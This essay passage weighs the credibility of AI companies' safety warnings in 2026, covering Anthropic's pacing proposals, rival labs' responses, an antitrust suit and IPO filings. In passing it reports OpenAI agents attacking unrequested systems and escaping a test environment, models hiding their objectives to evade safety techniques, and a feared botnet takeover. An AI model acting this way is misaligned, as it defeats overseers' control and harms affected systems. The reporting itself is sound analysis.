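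Giving up money or sales can also be a sign that a company believes the reason it gives. Anthropic refused to give the American military unrestricted lawful use of its models, because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September.

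That cost was real, but Anthropic may not have foreseen all of it, and only the loss it expected is evidence of conviction. It presumably expected to lose some defense work, but perhaps not that the president would tell every agency to drop it. Its decision to keep fighting in court is stronger evidence, because by then it knew how expensive the dispute had become. This suggests that Anthropic means what it says about surveillance and weapons. It is much weaker evidence for the company's views on other subjects, such as how fast AI is advancing.

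A company's claim also deserves more weight when the company has accepted terms that bind it. Anthropic, for example, gave up its veto over METR's reviews, though it can still end that arrangement.

Finally, a statement is more credible if someone can sue the company for making it falsely. This applies to the documents companies file when they sell shares, including Anthropic's.

An apparent sacrifice may also benefit the company. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April, it gave up sales, but serving fewer customers also saves computing power. Fortune reports that the company blamed an operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, so it may have had little capacity to spare at the time (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, November 2026). The restriction may also have pleased officials who worried about hacking. These possible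 benefits make the lost sales weaker evidence that the safety reason was true, though they don't show that it was false.

### The dispute over slowing down

*OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) pointed out in early June that both companies had just published papers warning that AI was advancing too fast for regulation to keep up. In the same two weeks, both had released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public.

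Companies that warn constantly will almost always have a recent warning when they file, so timing that looks suspicious may be coincidence. If a company issues a warning in nine of every ten fortnights, any given filing has a 90 percent chance of falling in a fortnight with a warning, whatever the motive. Anthropic had been issuing warnings for months. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) reports that in January the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 19,000-word essay on the risks to civilization.

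On September 12, Amodei went further and called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), giving two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. The second was that, in the incident involving Hugging Face, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group could take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers.

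This prediction usefully includes a date. By September 2027, an evaluator could test in a simulation whether the best models are anywhere near that capable.

Amodei proposed three steps: evaluators inside every leading company, coordination among companies in democracies on safety standards and the rate of progress, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first, and Amodei said pacing did not mean halting model training.

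#### Four companies agree in nine hours

The heads of the other leading companies responded favorably the same day: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI companies took nine hours to endorse a slower pace.

These four companies have similar interests, and three of them were replying in public to the fourth, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than four independent statements would be. If the statements were independent, and each were as informative as the announcement in the example, together they would raise an even chance to about 84 percent.

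Altman's reply is the most interesting of the three because in April he had called Anthropic's caution "fear-based marketing". He may have changed his mind, but the incident Amodei described involved OpenAI's own agents, and agreeing with him was an easy way to look responsible. Later that month, according to Fortune, OpenAI paused training for a second time after its agents again escaped a secure test environment. Pausing was a bigger sacrifice than agreeing with Amodei, so it is better evidence that OpenAI took the danger seriously, though a company with a security problem would have reason to pause whatever it thought about the pace of the industry.

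#### Google DeepMind gives two accounts

Companies also disagreed about whether AI was speeding up research. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind had seen no significant acceleration in its progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

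In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

These accounts can be reconciled. Suppose each year of progress takes twice as much research work as the year before, and AI doubles the work the staff can do. Progress would then stay steady, as the company said in October, and AI would still be a major reason for it, as Kavukcuoglu said in November. The situation may also have changed between the two statements.

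Each account also benefited Google. If AI isn't accelerating research, there is less reason to impose a speed limit, and if it is, Google looks as advanced as its rivals. The October account deserves somewhat more weight because it includes figures that an evaluator with access could check. It doesn't contradict Amodei, since progress could be speeding up at Anthropic but not at Google. Two months after Amodei's essay, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. That estimate supports him better than anything another chief executive said.

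### Fourteen days and six weeks

On November 30, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced two measures that the company would take alone. After training each model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using the model in research to make future models more capable. It had also delayed the start of *pre-training*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it.

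For the law, Amodei recommended a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A fixed wait limits how many times a year a new model can help build the next one, to 26 if the wait is 14 days and to between four and six if it is 60 to 90 days. If a new generation now takes about four months, Anthropic's 14-day wait would add at most 12 percent, while the recommended one could add 50 to 75 percent. But if AI became able to produce a new generation in two weeks, even the 14-day wait would halve the pace.

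Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's offer of a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and wants AI companies to stop. He supposes that six more generations might come between the start of full self-improvement and dangerous capabilities. Six such waits would add 84 days. According to Reuters, Amodei answers that even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. But Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, so the company could also drop it. If Anthropic wrote the wait into its published safety framework, California's law would probably require the company to follow it.

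The delay in training looks like a larger sacrifice. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead, it could lose about half its lead.

But Anthropic could use the idle computing power for safety research or to serve customers, which would recover part of the cost. Investors don't seem to have been alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the shares were up about 8 percent in early trading that day, at $98.85. Shares can rise on a single morning for many reasons, but the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic had announced a painful loss.

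Outsiders also can't tell whether Anthropic would have been ready to train in November. If it was short of chips or a dataset was late, Anthropic gave up nothing by waiting. The METR employees working inside the company could ask to see the original schedule and find out what, if anything, was holding the project up.

### What each company gains

| Company | Position on slowing down | What it gains if people believe it | What it risks |
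|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Slow the whole industry, with small steps alone | A protected lead, recruits, influence over new laws, and rules for rivals that it already follows | Sales and its lead, if others don't slow down |
| OpenAI | Agrees, and wants consistent federal requirements | A better reputation after the Hugging Face incident, help with selling shares, and one set of rules to follow | Time it could use to overtake Anthropic |
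| Google DeepMind | Agrees, but has given two accounts of its own pace | Less pressure for strict limits from one account, and a reputation for fast progress from the other | Credibility, if people compare the two |
| SpaceXAI | Agrees | Time to catch up if the leaders slow down first, and a part in setting the rules | Its chance to catch up, if the limits bind everyone |

Every position in the table gives the company that holds it some advantage, so finding an advantage doesn't help much in deciding whom to believe. A more useful question is what a company would do differently if the advantage were its only reason.

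If Anthropic issued warnings mainly to impress investors, for example, we would expect it to emphasize them when selling shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) closely reads the company's S-1, the form a company files with the American securities regulator before its first share sale. He thinks Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, downplays both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, and tries to sound like a normal company. This is fairly good evidence that the warnings are not a sales pitch to investors, though lawyers may also have toned down the text.

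The same document shows why slowing down alone would hurt a company. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's business plan depends on "closing the loop" (recursive self-improvement), and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. It treats pacing, except for embedded evaluators, as something the whole industry has to do together.

Anthropic would lose much less if every company slowed down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that when Amodei made his proposal, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing its share sale. Amodei more or less acknowledged the advantage when he wrote that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". His call for everyone to slow down is therefore weak evidence of sincerity, because a general slowdown would suit a leading company even if it weren't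 worried. The six-week delay is stronger evidence because Anthropic acted alone.

Safety also helps with recruitment, as Amodei (2026) openly said in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that when he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, those companies become much more interested in it. If he is right, part of Anthropic's safety spending pays for itself, which makes it weaker evidence of conviction but also gives rivals a reason to copy it.

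### Does safety talk limit competition?

On September 18, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, hoping to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that customers get less for their money when rivals agree to improve their products more slowly than competition would force them to (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say the agreement largely took shape on September 12, when the chief executives answered Amodei, but they trace its beginnings to a July statement in which senior employees of several companies wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

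The plaintiffs object to companies agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself or asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Much therefore depends on whether the September statements amounted to an agreement. Four executives could each publicly support slower progress without promising one another anything. Private messages about schedules would be much stronger evidence of an agreement, and so would a delay that made business sense only if the others delayed too.

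The suit puts the companies in an awkward position because the more firmly they deny that they agreed to slow down, the less their September statements look like commitments.

Amodei had acknowledged in his essay that some coordination would be legally difficult, and he asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the Chamber in November also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could specify, for instance, that companies may share a method for detecting misaligned models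 but not the release dates of their own models.

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation as part of a "conspiracy", but he also asked why the companies would want rules that could bankrupt them. They may believe the warnings. They may also expect rules that they can survive but smaller rivals can't.

#### The leaked bill

A draft law can help test that second answer because it shows in detail what a company is asking for. On October 16, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The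 bill would also override some state laws.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the draft was stronger than the main bill in some ways and weaker in others. He wasn't sure it would be better than passing nothing, because it would displace so much state law.

Critics found the draft bill too weak, which suggests that Anthropic's main aim was not to burden its rivals. But it could still have had a milder commercial motive. A company that already works with evaluators would spend little to comply with a moderate federal law, and it would have fewer state laws to follow. Or Anthropic may have had an innocent reason and softened the bill so that Congress might pass it.

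Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Six weeks later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Readers can compare the next draft with that statement. If it still overrides many state safety laws, the promise meant little.

#### The defense that the warnings came first

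The best defense Amodei offers is his work on AI risks in 2016, long before Anthropic existed. He could not have invented a concern in 2016 to promote a share sale in 2026, so this is good evidence that the concern is sincere.

It is weaker evidence for the proposal to slow down, which is much more recent. In his September essay, Amodei said that slowing AI "made little sense" when people suggested it in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about alignment from the weak models of the time. He now thinks current models are capable enough to study, so extra time would be useful. That argument is reasonable, and people can assess it without knowing his motives. But Anthropic also moved into the lead during the period in which he changed his mind, so the timing fits both the safety explanation and the commercial one.

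Executives accused of limiting competition might sincerely fear AI and still have made an illegal agreement about it. If a court found no agreement, that would not show that their warnings were accurate.

### When a false statement can end in court

Legal risk makes a company less likely to say something it knows is false. In the invented example, suppose the threat of a lawsuit cut the chance of a false announcement from 60 to 20 percent. The announcement would then raise the reader's estimate from 50 to about 82 percent, rather than to 60 percent.

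In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over its safety claims. A lawsuit is only an accusation, and most attorneys general face elections, so they have their own reasons to sue a famous company. But if the cases go ahead, the states can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, which an ordinary reader can't do. They could then compare what OpenAI told the public with what its staff knew at the time.

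The threat of such suits may also make companies' claims vaguer. American courts tend to treat general praise, such as "our most responsible release yet", as sales talk that no reasonable buyer would rely on. A precise claim about how often a safeguard works is much easier to disprove. Companies that fear a lawsuit may therefore publish fewer numbers, but the numbers they do publish will deserve more trust.

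The rules for selling shares are stricter. Investors can generally sue over an important false statement or misleading omission in a registration document such as an S-1, even if the company didn't mean to deceive them. Once the shares are trading, investors can also sue over statements made elsewhere, including in a chief executive's essay, but they usually have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

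Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26. The risk section has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing for its share sale, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. The length proves little, because listing a risk makes a company harder to sue if the risk comes true, which gives it a reason to list everything. The law is also designed to protect investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic wrote little about the risks to everyone else.

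Still, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people at the company share this concern. Legal caution explains a warning about cyberattacks better than one about extinction, because no one could sue the company after extinction.

#### One passage and its public counterpart

According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors in the S-1 that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. It warned that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".

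Five weeks later, Amodei told the public that the risks of AI can never be zero, but that "with the right choices, we can make them very small."

Both statements can be true, since Anthropic could have trouble measuring alignment now and learn to do it better. But a company that can't measure alignment well will struggle to know whether it has made the right choices. Someone who read only the essay would be more confident than someone who read only the filing. That difference fits the documents' purposes, because a company protects itself in a prospectus by emphasizing what could go wrong, while an essay calling for new laws has to persuade people that those laws would work.

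Nolan notes that Amodei has also put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, which few people would call very small. The phrase "with the right choices" can account for the difference. Suppose the risk is 2 percent if companies and governments choose well and 40 percent if they don't, and the chance that they choose well is 60 percent. The overall risk is then about 17 percent. Quoting the reassuring sentence without its condition therefore leaves out most of the danger that Amodei sees.
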